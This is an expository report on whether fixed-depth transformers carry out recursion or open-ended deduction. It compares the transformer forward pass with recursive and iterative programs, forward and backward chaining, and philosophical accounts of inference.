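# Whether fixed-depth transformers perform recursion or open-ended deduction

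## The transformer's forward pass and the question it raises

A transformer is a neural network that predicts how a text continues by passing it through a fixed number of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and the models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude descend from it. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. An input passes through each layer once, however difficult the text is, and the network then outputs its prediction.

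The number of steps in a recursion or a deduction usually depends on the problem. A recursive procedure calls itself on smaller and smaller parts of a problem until there is nothing left to divide, and a deduction takes as many steps as it needs to get from the premises to the conclusion. A transformer's forward pass always stops after the same number of layers, but researchers use both words for what happens inside it. Whether the words fit depends partly on how the network works and partly on what the words mean.

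### From text to prediction

The network first splits its text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A lookup table then supplies a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). The network also needs some information about the order of the tokens. From here on, the model holds one vector for each position in the text, and the layers only change these vectors.

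A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The layer computes three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value, from the vector at each position. It scores each position's query against the keys, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. This lets the position that holds "it" take in information from the position of the noun that "it" refers to. In models that generate text, a mask restricts each position to information from itself and earlier positions. The second part, the feed-forward part (often called an MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets the negative numbers in the result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the original transformer, this expanded a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048 and then reduced it to 512.

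Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing hₖ for the vectors as they stand after layer k, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the computation of one layer as follows:

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attentionₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + FeedForwardₖ(h′ₖ)

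The running total at a position is called the "residual stream". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes layers as reading from it and writing to it, which are terms for multiplications and additions. The order of the layers matters for the present question because layer k receives only what earlier layers have written. If layer 30 computes that a bracketed expression equals 1, layer 31 can use that result, but layer 12 cannot, at that position or any other, because layer 12's input does not depend on layer 30.

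After the last layer, an output step called the unembedding converts the final vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Only the prediction at the last position is used to continue the text. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in a prediction for the next token.

### A set number of stages, and the loop around them

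The layers of an ordinary transformer have the same form but separate weights, which are the numbers in its matrices that training adjusts. Vaswani and colleagues state that the feed-forward part uses the same weights at every position but different weights in each layer. A rule that training has put into layer 5 is therefore not available in layer 6 unless training puts it there too. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) represents a network of four separate layers as f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))), where the four functions may have little in common, and a network that reuses one learned step as f(f(f(f(x)))). Looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly, have the second form. Here, "fixed-depth transformer" means the ordinary kind, with separate layers whose number is set before the network receives any input.

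A program can divide by 7 through repeated subtraction. It needs one instruction, to subtract 7, and one test, whether the remainder is still 7 or more. The same code subtracts twice for 20 and a hundred times for 700. A 48-layer transformer uses 48 layers for both numbers. It may divide by some quicker method, so the comparison does not show that it must fail at 700, only that it cannot handle a harder problem by running more layers in a forward pass.

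A longer input adds parallel work within each layer of a transformer, but it doesn't add layers. The recurrent networks that were standard before 2017 processed text one position at a time, computing each state from the previous one, so the number of sequential steps grew with the length of the text. This made them slow to train, and the transformer was designed to avoid this sequential processing. According to Vaswani and colleagues, a self-attention layer connects all positions in a constant number of sequential operations. Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies which problems a constant number of such stages can solve.

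Generating text does involve a loop, but the loop is outside the network. A forward pass yields one token. To write a sentence, an ordinary program appends that token to the text and runs the whole network again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces an end marker or the program reaches a limit. A chat window hides this process by presenting the reply as one finished block, as Lincroft and colleagues point out. A reply of 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes, and a result from a late layer of one pass can reach the early layers of the next only through the token that the program appended. A single forward pass therefore has a fixed number of stages, but the whole generating system does not. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, makes use of this difference.

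### Two problems whose steps come in order

Two small problems will serve as examples throughout. The first is the Boolean expression NOT(1 AND (0 OR 1)), in which 1 means true and 0 means false. The innermost bracket comes first, and 0 OR 1 is 1 because OR needs only one true input. AND can be evaluated only after this, because it needs the result as an input, and 1 AND 1 is 1. NOT then reverses this, so the answer is 0. The number of levels nested inside one another is called the nesting depth, which is three here.

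An expression's depth differs from its length. In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, Zhiyuan He (2026) trained small transformers on expressions of this sort and measured an expression's length by its number of operators. The expression (0 OR 1) AND (1 OR 0) has three operators, like the first example, but it is only two levels deep because neither OR needs the result of the other. A layer works on all positions at once, so it might well evaluate both ORs together. If one layer can resolve only one level, as He explicitly assumes, the first expression needs at least three layers and the second needs two.

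The order of the symbols also matters, because the mask prevents a position from attending to later ones. In the experiments by He, each operator follows its inputs, so its position can attend to everything needed to evaluate it. The first example becomes 1 0 1 + * −, with + for OR, * for AND and − for NOT.

Replacing the first 1 in the example with 0 gives NOT(0 AND (0 OR 1)). This equals 1 whatever the inner bracket contains, because AND with a 0 always gives 0. A network that answers correctly may therefore never have evaluated the inner bracket.

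The second problem is a chain of rules. If A is true, A implies B, and B implies C, is C true? Vompa and Tammet (2026) train networks on larger problems of this kind in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, using standard terms. "A is true" is a fact. "A implies B" is a rule, with A as its premise and B as its conclusion. A rule may have several premises, all of which must hold. The question about C is the query. One way to answer it is forward chaining, which starts with a list of the known facts. Each round adds the conclusion of every rule whose premises are already on the list. The first round adds B, and the second adds C, because B must be on the list before the rule "B implies C" can be used. The proof depth of C, the number of successive rounds needed to reach it, is two.

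If the chain continues to "Y implies Z", deriving Z takes 25 rounds, whereas fifty rules that each lead directly from A to a different conclusion take only one. If the query does not follow from the facts, forward chaining continues until a round adds nothing new, so a "no" may also take many rounds. The wording of "is C true?" does not show how many rounds the answer will take.

The order of the rules also matters. If "B implies C" comes before "A implies B", the position that holds the first rule cannot attend to the second. Vompa and Tammet address this by removing the causal mask within the problem statement, so that every position there can attend to every other.

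### What training covers, and how researchers look inside

Training adjusts the weights over many examples so that the predictions are correct more often. The training distribution is the population these examples come from, including how often each kind of example occurs. In the Boolean experiments by He, the training expressions had at most five operators, and the test expressions had up to ten levels of nesting. Vompa and Tammet trained on problems with up to six rounds and 30 different symbols, and tested on problems with up to twelve rounds and 60 symbols. Success on problems deeper than any in training is called depth generalisation.

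The make-up of the distribution can matter as much as its range. When a computer generates facts and rules at random, the frequency of chains falls exponentially with their length, so Vompa and Tammet had to balance their data by depth. Random problems also contain accidental clues. In one of their datasets, the number of times the queried symbol occurs in a problem had a correlation of 0.43 with the answer "provable". A network could beat chance there by counting occurrences, without following any rules. A method like that is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on most training cases without carrying out the intended procedure. A score on familiar problems may not be enough to distinguish a shortcut from the intended procedure.

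For this reason, much of the evidence comes from inside the network. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies the output step to the vectors of a middle layer, as though the network ended there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The view is partial because a middle layer may hold information in a form that the output step cannot decode.

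A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the network's vectors to recover a chosen fact, such as the value of the inner bracket in the first example. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the vector, but Barez and colleagues stress that the network may not use it.

Researchers use activation patching to test whether a model uses the information in a vector. They copy the vector from one run into the same place in another and check whether the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues describe a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" but switches to "Paris" when it receives a vector from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". The same test could be applied to NOT(1 AND (0 OR 1)) and NOT(1 AND (0 OR 0)), whose answers are 0 and 1. If copying one vector from the second run into the first changes the answer from 0 to 1, that vector carried information on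 which the answer depends.

### The dispute over the words

Some researchers find "recursive" and "deductive" natural descriptions of what these tools and tests reveal. Vompa and Tammet call the computation in a single forward pass "implicit deductive reasoning", implicit because the network writes down no steps. They trace the idea to Clark and colleagues in 2020 and Tafjord and colleagues in 2021, who presented transformers as "soft theorem provers" that could handle proofs deeper than those in training. They also report later findings that such models often relied on accidental features of their training data. Vompa and Tammet's own networks needed written-out steps to go reliably beyond their training depths, but the two researchers still call the computation without written steps "deductive".

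Others hold that the networks only imitate such procedures, and only up to a limit. In *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024) write that transformers "are not architecturally recursive—they do not call themselves", and they prefer the word "emulate". They trained small transformers on tasks with a recursive definition, such as listing the nodes of a tree in a given order, and reconstructed the methods the networks had learned. These were shortcuts that failed on cases that were rare in training. Yet they accept that one could construct a transformer that does such a task correctly up to some bounded length, so their criticism of the trained networks is separate from their point about the architecture.

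Everyone in this dispute agrees that the number of layers is fixed. They disagree about how much that fact counts against using the words "recursion" and "deduction", and this disagreement can appear within a single paper. One paper states that transformers "process Boolean algebra expressions recursively", with inner operations resolved in earlier layers and outer ones in later layers. A page later, it denies that the same kind of network develops "true recursive reasoning capabilities", because accuracy collapses on deeper expressions. The first claim is about the order in which results appear inside the network, while the second is about a method that would work on expressions of any depth.

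## What "recursion" means

Researchers use "recursion" to mean a way of defining a function, a way of running a program, a shape that data can have, or a kind of rule that works through data of that shape piece by piece. One of these can be present without the others. For example, a program can process nested data without using a recursive method, and a computer can evaluate some recursively defined functions in one step.

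### Functions defined by recursion

The mathematical sense is the oldest. A definition by recursion gives a function's value for the smallest input, which is the base case, and adds a recursive clause that fixes every other value in terms of values for smaller inputs. The factorial of 4, for example, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. The definition for all positive whole numbers has two lines:

factorial(1) = 1

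factorial(n) = n × factorial(n − 1), if n is greater than 1

The second line can use "factorial" on both sides without being circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) explains that we can find any value by applying the line repeatedly, one number lower each time, until we reach the base case.

Logicians have a general form for such definitions, called primitive recursion. Given two functions f and g that are already available, it defines a new function h:

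h(x, 0) = f(x)

h(x, y + 1) = g(x, y, h(x, y))

The primitive recursive functions are the smallest class that contains zero, the function that adds one, and the functions that pick one item from a list of inputs, and that is closed under two operations. One is composition, which feeds the outputs of some functions into another. The other is the scheme above, in which the value of y determines in advance how many times g runs. Addition is repeated adding of one, multiplication is repeated addition, and exponentiation is repeated multiplication. Nearly all the functions of ordinary arithmetic belong to the class.

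Some computable functions are not primitive recursive. The best known is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any primitive recursive function. The wider class of general recursive functions allows one more operation, a search through 0, 1, 2 and so on for the first number that meets a condition, provided that such a number always exists. The search has no length limit set in advance. The general recursive functions are exactly those that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, can compute for every input.

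Because of that result, logicians came to use "recursive" for anything computable. In this sense, every program that always halts computes a "recursive" function, even if the program repeats nothing. Soare's *Computability and Recursion* (1996) traces the usage to Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene, who adopted the word in the 1930s. Turing and Kurt Gödel both preferred "computable", and Martin Davis recalled that Gödel reacted sharply when Davis said "recursive function theory" in the early 1950s. Soare calls the usage the Recursion Convention and recommends that his field abandon it, partly because outsiders misunderstand it.

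The narrower mathematical sense is also too broad to describe how a system works. The constant function that always returns 0 fits the scheme, and so does the function that subtracts one, although its clause, pred(y + 1) = y, never uses an earlier value of the function. Any finite table of values fits too. Suppose a function has the values 5, 2 and 9 at the inputs 0, 1 and 2, and 0 everywhere else. One can define it by multiplying each value by a test that equals 1 at the right input and 0 elsewhere, then adding the products, and all of these operations are primitive recursive. Once the texts and tokens are numbered, the same construction covers a transformer's top-ranked next token for every text up to some maximum length. It would also cover a network whose answers were chosen at random and then fixed. Recursion in this sense is a property of a function's definition, so a claim about what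 happens between a transformer's first and last layers needs a sense that applies to processes.

### Procedures that call themselves

Abelson and Sussman (1996), in *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, a textbook that the Source Academy also publishes with examples in Python, distinguish a recursive procedure from a recursive process. A procedure is recursive if its text refers to the procedure itself. A process is what happens when the program runs, and it is recursive if it builds up a chain of deferred operations. A program that follows the definition of the factorial line by line produces such a chain:

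```
factorial(4)
4 × factorial(3)
4 × (3 × factorial(2))
4 × (3 × (2 × factorial(1)))
4 × (3 × (2 × 1))
4 × (3 × 2)
4 × 6
24
```

By the fourth line, three multiplications are pending, and none of them can start until factorial(1) returns a value. The computer records this unfinished work on a stack, a pile from which it takes the most recent record first. Computing factorial(n) leaves n − 1 multiplications pending, so the memory needed grows with n.

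A second program computes the same function with an accumulator, a variable that holds the running product. The product and a counter both start at 1. At each step the program multiplies the product by the counter and then adds one to the counter, stopping when the counter exceeds n. For the factorial of 4, the product and counter run through (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (6, 4) and (24, 5). The program never postpones a multiplication, so someone who interrupted it at (6, 4) could resume it from those two numbers and n. In the first program, a partial result of 6 would not be enough, because the computer would also need a record that it still has to multiply by 4.

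Abelson and Sussman call the second process iterative. It keeps its state in a fixed number of variables, updates them by a fixed rule, and usually has a test for when to stop. A machine with a fixed set of registers can run it, but the recursive process needs a stack.

Both programs compute the same function and produce the partial products 1, 2, 6 and 24 in the same order, so an observer who saw the inputs, outputs and partial products could not tell which program was running. Only the waiting multiplications distinguish the two. A researcher who found partial products inside a network would therefore still not know whether its process was recursive in this sense or iterative.

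The text of a program can also mislead, because a recursive procedure can produce an iterative process. This happens when a programmer writes the accumulator version as a procedure whose last step is to call itself with the new product and counter. An exercise in the same textbook gives two recursive procedures for adding a and b that differ only slightly in wording. The first subtracts one from a, calls itself, and adds one to the result. The second subtracts one from a, adds one to b, and then calls itself. For 4 + 5, the first builds up four waiting additions, while the second moves through the pairs (4, 5), (3, 6), (2, 7), (1, 8) and (0, 9), and returns 9.

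A stack is a natural way to evaluate nested expressions. To evaluate NOT(1 AND (0 OR 1)) from the outside in, a program must store NOT while it evaluates AND, and store both while it evaluates OR. If each operator comes after its inputs, as in 1 0 1 + * − (where +, * and − mean OR, AND and NOT), the program no longer has to store operators, but it still has to store values. Reading from left to right, it holds 1, 0 and 1 after three symbols. The + replaces the last two values with 1, the * replaces the remaining two with 1, and the − replaces that with 0. With this method, deeper nesting can require holding more values at once.

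### Embedded data, and a quarrel in linguistics

Data are recursive when an item can contain items of its own kind. An arithmetic expression, for instance, is either a number or two expressions joined by + or ×. Zhang and colleagues give an English example in which one relative clause contains another: "Alvin, who studies in Chicago, which is a city on Lake Michigan, enjoys fishing."

Linguists have disagreed about whether "recursion" means such embedding since 2002, when Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that recursion might be the part of language that only humans have. Critics pointed to languages with little embedding, and other researchers tested whether animals could process embedded patterns. Watumull, Hauser and colleagues (2014) argue in *On recursion* that both groups mistook a property of the output for a property of the rule that generates it. They set three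 conditions for recursion: a rule must compute its outputs rather than list them, use earlier outputs as inputs to build increasingly complex structures, and be capable of continuing without bound. Their example is a machine that calculates the digits of π. Even if its tape has room for only two digits, its rule determines the third, which a table of the first two digits does not.

The philosopher Lobina thought this account "wholly mistaken". In Lobina (2014), *When linguists talk mathematical logic*, he objects that it rests on a shortened quotation from Gödel, and that the full passage defines the class of primitive recursive functions, not recursion itself. He locates recursion in the self-call, the step where factorial(n) invokes factorial(n − 1). A self-call need not build structure, since the factorial of 3 is a value returned by a separate computation, not a component of the factorial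 of 4. Computation doesn't require a self-call either, because a Turing machine only writes and erases symbols according to a table. Lobina suspects that Chomsky's usage comes largely from the Recursion Convention, which counts any computing procedure as recursive.

He seems to be right about the passage from Gödel. The complete text lists several ways a function can enter a class, and one of them is being a constant function, which could hardly be a mark of recursion. But the two sides are closer on embedding than their tone suggests. Both treat recursion as a matter of how outputs are produced, and Lobina and García-Albea recommend keeping the word for mechanisms. Not everyone has followed this recommendation. Martins, Bergmann and colleagues still write of "recursive hierarchical embedding" in a paper accepted in 2025.

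An iterative process can handle nested data. To check that the brackets in ((())) match, a program can add one to a counter for each opening bracket and subtract one for each closing bracket. The brackets match if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. This process needs only a single number. Conversely, the first factorial program builds up a long chain of deferred operations, even though its input and output are numbers with no nested structure. A network that handles nested text correctly can therefore process recursive data, but its method could still be iterative, like the bracket counter.

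### Structural recursion

Programming-language researchers have a stricter notion of recursion, in which a function's definition follows the structure of its data. The data belongs to an inductive type, which is defined by a complete list of the ways to construct an item. Some of these constructors are base cases, which need no existing item of the type. The others build a larger item from one or more existing ones. For example, in the type of Boolean expressions, 0 and 1 are the base cases, NOT takes one expression, and AND and OR take two.

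A function on an inductive type is structurally recursive if it handles each constructor and calls itself only on the smaller items inside the current one. Every call removes a layer, and items have finitely many layers, so the process must end. Evaluating Boolean expressions takes five clauses:

value(0) = 0

value(1) = 1

value(NOT a) = 1 − value(a)

value(a AND b) = value(a) × value(b)

value(a OR b) = the larger of value(a) and value(b)

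These lines cover nesting three levels deep as well as three thousand. The rule depends on how the pieces fit together, not on their names. Zhang and colleagues rename a type of whole numbers "dinosaur" and its two constructors "shampoo" and "pencil", and observe that one can then add dinosaurs.

*Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, uses the task of adding one to a binary number written with its lowest digit first. The number 1 becomes 01. If a longer number starts with 0, that 0 becomes 1 and the rest stays the same. If it starts with 1, that 1 becomes 0 and the procedure calls itself to add one to the rest. For example, eleven is 1101 in this order. The first two calls each change a 1 to 0, and the third changes the remaining 01 to 11. The result is 0011, which is twelve. The number of calls depends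 on how many 1s come first, so a short number can need more calls than a long one.

The researchers trained transformers on examples of this task; the discussion of mechanisms covers the results. They also point out a difficulty with any such experiment. Training examples are an extensional description of the function, a list of some inputs with their outputs. They don't state the rule for when to recurse, which is an intensional description. Any finite list of examples fits many rules, including one that merely memorises the list.

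### A table, a formula, eight copies and a jump

Some small programs correctly solve the same recursively defined problem in different ways. They are useful because, unlike a trained network, they have code that anyone can read.

A program can return the factorials of 1 to 10 from a lookup table of ten stored numbers. Given 4, it returns 24 without first computing the factorial of 3, as a recursive program would. It has no answer for 11, and more memory would only help if someone else worked out the new entries. Looking up an entry is not a recursive process, even if a recursive program computed the table. Training could in principle produce a similar network, one that stores answers from a recursive program but contains no recursive program itself.

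The closed form for a sum is a harder case. The sum of the whole numbers from 0 to n has a recursive definition, with sum(0) = 0 and sum(n + 1) = sum(n) + (n + 1). For n = 100, this produces the partial sums 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on up to 5,050. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer without the partial sums, by multiplying 100 by 101 to get 10,100 and halving it. Because the formula is correct for every n, testing its answers can't distinguish it from the recursion. A network that succeeded on problems far deeper than those in its training might have found something like this formula, which would be a better method than the recursion but a different one. A circuit that multiplies 100 by 101 may well repeat some operation internally too, so anyone who claims that a network performs recursion has to specify whether they mean repeated addition along the series or a repeated step inside the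 multiplication.

Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, sometimes unroll a loop by writing out its body several times in a row. Suppose a compiler unrolls the accumulator program for factorials into eight copies and leaves out the jump back to the start. Each copy compares the counter with n and passes the numbers on unchanged if the counter is already larger. For the factorial of 4, only the first four copies change the numbers. The code is correct up to 8, but at 9 it returns 40,320, the factorial of 8, instead of 362,880. More running time would not help, because the code has no instructions left to run. If the compiler keeps the jump, the block of eight copies can repeat and this limit disappears.

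The eight copies are the most like an ordinary transformer of these programs. But they match because the compiler copied them from one loop, and nothing guarantees that layers with separate weights will match.

In the last case, the accumulator program is written as a procedure that ends by calling itself, which programmers call a tail call. Since no work remains after the call, the computer does not need to store where to return, and a compiler can replace the call with instructions to update the variables and jump to the beginning. Abelson and Sussman explain that the Scheme standard requires implementations to run tail calls in constant memory. Most Python implementations do not run them this way, so the same kind of procedure uses more memory with each call.

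After the replacement, the machine code contains no self-call, but it produces the same results and intermediate values as before. Zhang and colleagues are right that transformers "do not call themselves," but neither does this machine code, so the absence of a self-call does not show whether a system carries out the repeated procedure. The jump is still a relevant difference, because it returns the computer to the same instructions and a forward pass has no equivalent.

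### Four tests

These cases suggest four tests for a claim that a system carries out a recursive procedure. The tests were written for this report and are not a standard from the literature.

1. Right results: the system gives correct answers over a stated range of depths.
2. Real intermediate steps: the partial results that the procedure calls for occur inside the system, and later steps depend on them.
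3. One rule reused: a single stored rule produces the successive steps, each time working on earlier results. Separate copies of a rule do not count.
4. Extension: the system solves deeper cases when it gets more resources, such as time or memory, but no new training or reprogramming.

To pass the second test, a computer working out the factorial of 4 must use the intermediate result, 6, to get its answer, not just hold it somewhere. If someone changes that 6 to 7 just before the last multiplication, the answer should become 28. The lookup table also holds a 6, as its entry for the factorial of 3, but changing that entry leaves the answer for 4 at 24. In activation patching, researchers change a network's vectors in much the same way.

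The fourth test has a precedent in Watumull and colleagues, who argue that people can process more complex sentences when given more time and external memory, with no change to their internal program. The test also distinguishes a limit on memory from a limit in the method. A recursive program whose stack has room for a thousand pending multiplications will fail on the factorial of 2,000 until someone enlarges the stack, but the eight copies would have to be recompiled to handle a larger input.

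| Program | Right results | Real intermediate steps | One rule reused | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial with deferred multiplications | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tail call turned into a jump | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lookup table | Up to 10 | No | No | No |
| Closed form for the sum | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Loop unrolled into eight copies | Up to 8 | Yes | No | No |

Reusing a rule does not guarantee that a program will work at greater depths. A loop could compute factorials by looking up each product in a stored table that stops at 40,320, the factorial of 8. It would apply the same rule at each step but still fail at the factorial of 9, however long it ran. Conversely, a program of fixed size that carries out the real steps at every depth must reuse something, because it has no room for a separate rule at each level.

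Definitions of recursion differ in which of the listed conditions they require. A permissive definition requires only correct results and real intermediate steps, so under it the eight copies compute factorials recursively up to 8. A moderate definition also requires reusing one rule, which excludes the eight copies but includes the loop with the limited table. A strict definition requires all four conditions.

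None of the tests distinguishes recursion from iteration, and the accumulator program passes all of them. Johnson-Laird and colleagues would accept this, since they say that children who perform and describe repeated loops of operations are reasoning recursively, according to a summary of their work, *Recursion in programs, thought, and language*. Watumull and colleagues would object, because they deny that feeding each result into the next step is enough to match recursion in language. An animal does this when it finds its way by adding up its movements, but adding vectors yields only another vector and no hierarchy. Anyone who wants Abelson and Sussman's narrower meaning can make the second test stricter by requiring that the system contain the deferred operations as well as the partial results.

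The evidence needed to call a network recursive depends on how strictly the word is defined. Under a permissive definition, it is enough that the network resolves the inner brackets of an expression in earlier layers and the outer ones in later layers, and that its answers depend on those results. Under a moderate definition, researchers would still have to find out whether the layers apply the same rule.

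## What "deduction" means, and what makes it open-ended

Like "recursion", "deduction" can refer to several things, including a conclusion following from premises, a series of steps from the premises to the conclusion, and a person's reasoning through those steps. When a network correctly answers "is C true?", it gives the right verdict on whether C follows from the premises, but this doesn't show that it went through any steps or reasoned as a person does.

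### Consequence, derivation and inferring

Logical consequence is a relation between sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* traces one account of this relation to the logician Alfred Tarski. On that account, a conclusion is a consequence of some premises if it is true in every model in which all the premises are true. For simple rule problems, a model is a choice of true or false for each proposition. The premises "A is true", "A implies B" and "B implies C" involve three propositions, which allow eight models. Only the model in which A, B and C are all true satisfies every premise, so C is a consequence, whether or not anyone works it out.

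Deduction differs from other good arguments because true premises guarantee its conclusion. By contrast, if every swan seen so far has been white, the next one is probably white too, but it could be black.

A derivation is a sequence of sentences, each of which is either a premise or comes from earlier sentences by a rule of inference. The rule that matters most here is modus ponens, which lets one add B once A and "if A then B" are available. A derivation of C from the premises above contains B. A proof system is sound if it derives only consequences of the premises, and complete if it can derive every consequence. A program that uses a sound and complete system gives the same verdicts as one that checks all the models.

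In artificial intelligence, "deduction" often means judging whether a statement follows from others. For example, the textbook section *Propositional Definite Clauses* defines the problem of deduction as determining whether a proposition is a logical consequence of a knowledge base (a set of facts and rules). A program can solve this problem without deriving anything. Vompa and Tammet aim for something stronger when they call their networks' reasoning "deductive", because they designed their training to bring the networks' direct answers closer to forward chaining.

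Inferring is something a reasoner does. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), the philosopher Paul Boghossian distinguishes an argument, which is a set of propositions with one marked as the conclusion, from an inference, which is "a movement of thought". For example, someone makes an inference when they remember that it rained last night and conclude that the streets are wet. People also infer things that do not follow, and they never infer most of the consequences of what they believe.

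### Rules and premises

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is a comic dialogue about the difference between having a rule and using it. The Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid: that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this but still does not accept the conclusion. Achilles then adds another statement, that if all three are true, the conclusion must be true, and the Tortoise grants that too. Months later, Achilles's notebook contains a thousand and one steps, with several million still to come.

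Each new statement gives the Tortoise another premise, but the Tortoise never draws a conclusion from its premises. Computer programs keep premises separate from the step that draws conclusions. In the textbook's forward-chaining program, "if A then B" is an entry in the knowledge base, while modus ponens is built into the code's main loop. If a programmer replaced the loop with a statement of modus ponens in the knowledge base, the program would never derive anything.

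The rules in a transformer's prompt are like the entries in that knowledge base. Whatever turns "A is true" and "A implies B" into B has to be in the weights. An instruction in the prompt to apply modus ponens might help, but only if the weights already make the network respond to it correctly. To show that a network derives conclusions, researchers therefore have to find something in its computation that applies the rules.

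### Must a reasoner see that the conclusion follows?

Some philosophers think that inferring takes more than this. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, proposed the Taking Condition, by which a thinker infers only if they take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason. He defends it with the example of a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think of all the suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but the man has not inferred anything. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, considers whether this is because the first thought doesn't really support the second. He rejects that explanation because people still reason when they reason badly, from premises that don't support their conclusions. On this view, the gloomy man isn't inferring because he doesn't think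 his fun is a reason to believe in the suffering.

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, object that the taking condition is too demanding. Children and animals seem to reason, but they may have no concept of a reason or of entailment. The condition may also lead to a regress. If a detective must believe that the butler's fingerprints on the weapon support his guilt before she can infer it, she presumably inferred that belief from something more general about fingerprints, and that inference would need its own taking belief. Carroll's problem also returns if the taking belief serves as an extra premise, because the thinker must then take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on without end.

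Boghossian responds to both regresses. He holds that the most basic takings need no earlier inference because they come from intuition, a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. To explain how a taking leads to a conclusion, he compares it to a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left, which guides the stroke without the player having to infer anything from it. This makes it plausible that a general state can guide a particular act, but it does not explain how a taking does so. McHugh and Way had already raised that question as an objection to the appeal to intuition. Wright (2012) and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, would also drop the taking condition.

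The outcome of this debate matters less for networks than one might expect. Boghossian excludes machines from inference in his sense because nobody holds them responsible for their reasoning; at most, people blame the designers, builders or users. That excludes a theorem prover that can run for a week as well as a transformer with twelve layers, so the number of layers can only bear on whether a network carries out derivations. He doesn't mind if others use "inference" for processes without any taking, as long as they remember the difference in responsibility.

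### The same problem forwards and backwards

Derivations vary in how much work they need and in how much of that work has to happen in order. The textbook section has a small example with two facts, D and E, and five rules:

```
if B and C, then A
if D and E, then B
if G and E, then B
if A and G, then F
if E, then C
```

Rules of this form are Horn clauses, of the kind called definite clauses. The query is A.

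Forward chaining starts from the facts. In the first round, D and E give B, and E gives C. In the second round, B and C give A. A third round adds nothing, because F requires G, and no fact or rule supplies G. The derivation of A uses three rule applications, but its proof depth is two, because B and C do not depend on each other. A person applying one rule at a time would need three steps, while a machine that applies every available rule at once needs two rounds.

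Backward chaining starts from the query and keeps a list of goals still to prove. It replaces a goal with the premises of a rule that concludes it, and crosses off a goal that is a fact. If the program always works on the leftmost goal and picks the right rule for B, the list changes as follows:

```
A
B, C
D, E, C
E, C
C
E
(empty)
```

This takes six steps, three with rules and three with facts, because E comes up twice. The proof depth is still two. If the program had picked the rule "if G and E, then B", it would have got stuck on G and had to go back and try the other. But it never tries the rule for F, whereas forward chaining derives everything it can, relevant or not.

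When a query does not follow, the order in which a backward chainer tries its subgoals can greatly affect how much work it does. To prove F, it needs A and G. If it starts with A, it may complete the six-step proof of A before finding that nothing supports G, whereas if it starts with G, it stops after one replacement. Vompa and Tammet point out that a provable query has the same proof depth in either direction, but the effort needed to show that a query is unprovable depends on the algorithm. They measure unprovable queries by the number of forward rounds that add something new.

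The number of steps can also grow much faster than the depth. Brachman and Levesque (2005) describe propositions arranged in levels, with no facts at the bottom. Each goal has two possible rules, each leading to a different goal one level down. A simple backward chainer given a goal at level k takes about 2ᵏ steps to fail, more than a million for k = 20. Forward chaining stops immediately because it has no facts to start from. With a fact at the bottom, forward chaining would reach level 20 in twenty rounds.

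Being able to continue indefinitely also doesn't guarantee an answer. Suppose C is a fact and the rules are "if A, then G", "if B, then A", "if A, then B" and "if C, then G". A backward chainer that tries the rules in this order goes from G to A, from A to B, from B back to A, and so on forever, unless it checks for loops. Forward chaining derives G from C and halts.

### When no limit comes first

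Here, a deductive procedure is open-ended if its design does not limit in advance how many steps it can take on a problem. If a machine can apply many rules at once, each round of rule applications counts as one step. Forward chaining is open-ended because it runs until a round adds no new conclusions. A version that always stopped after six rounds would not be open-ended, even if it solved every problem anyone had given it so far.

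Propositional Horn problems are only mildly open-ended, because a program can calculate how many rounds will be enough as soon as it has read the problem. Each round except the last must add at least one new proposition, so the proof depth cannot exceed the number of propositions that are not already facts. The example has seven propositions and two facts, so a program could run five rounds and stop, though two are enough for A. Primitive recursion is similar, because one of its inputs determines the number of repetitions in advance.

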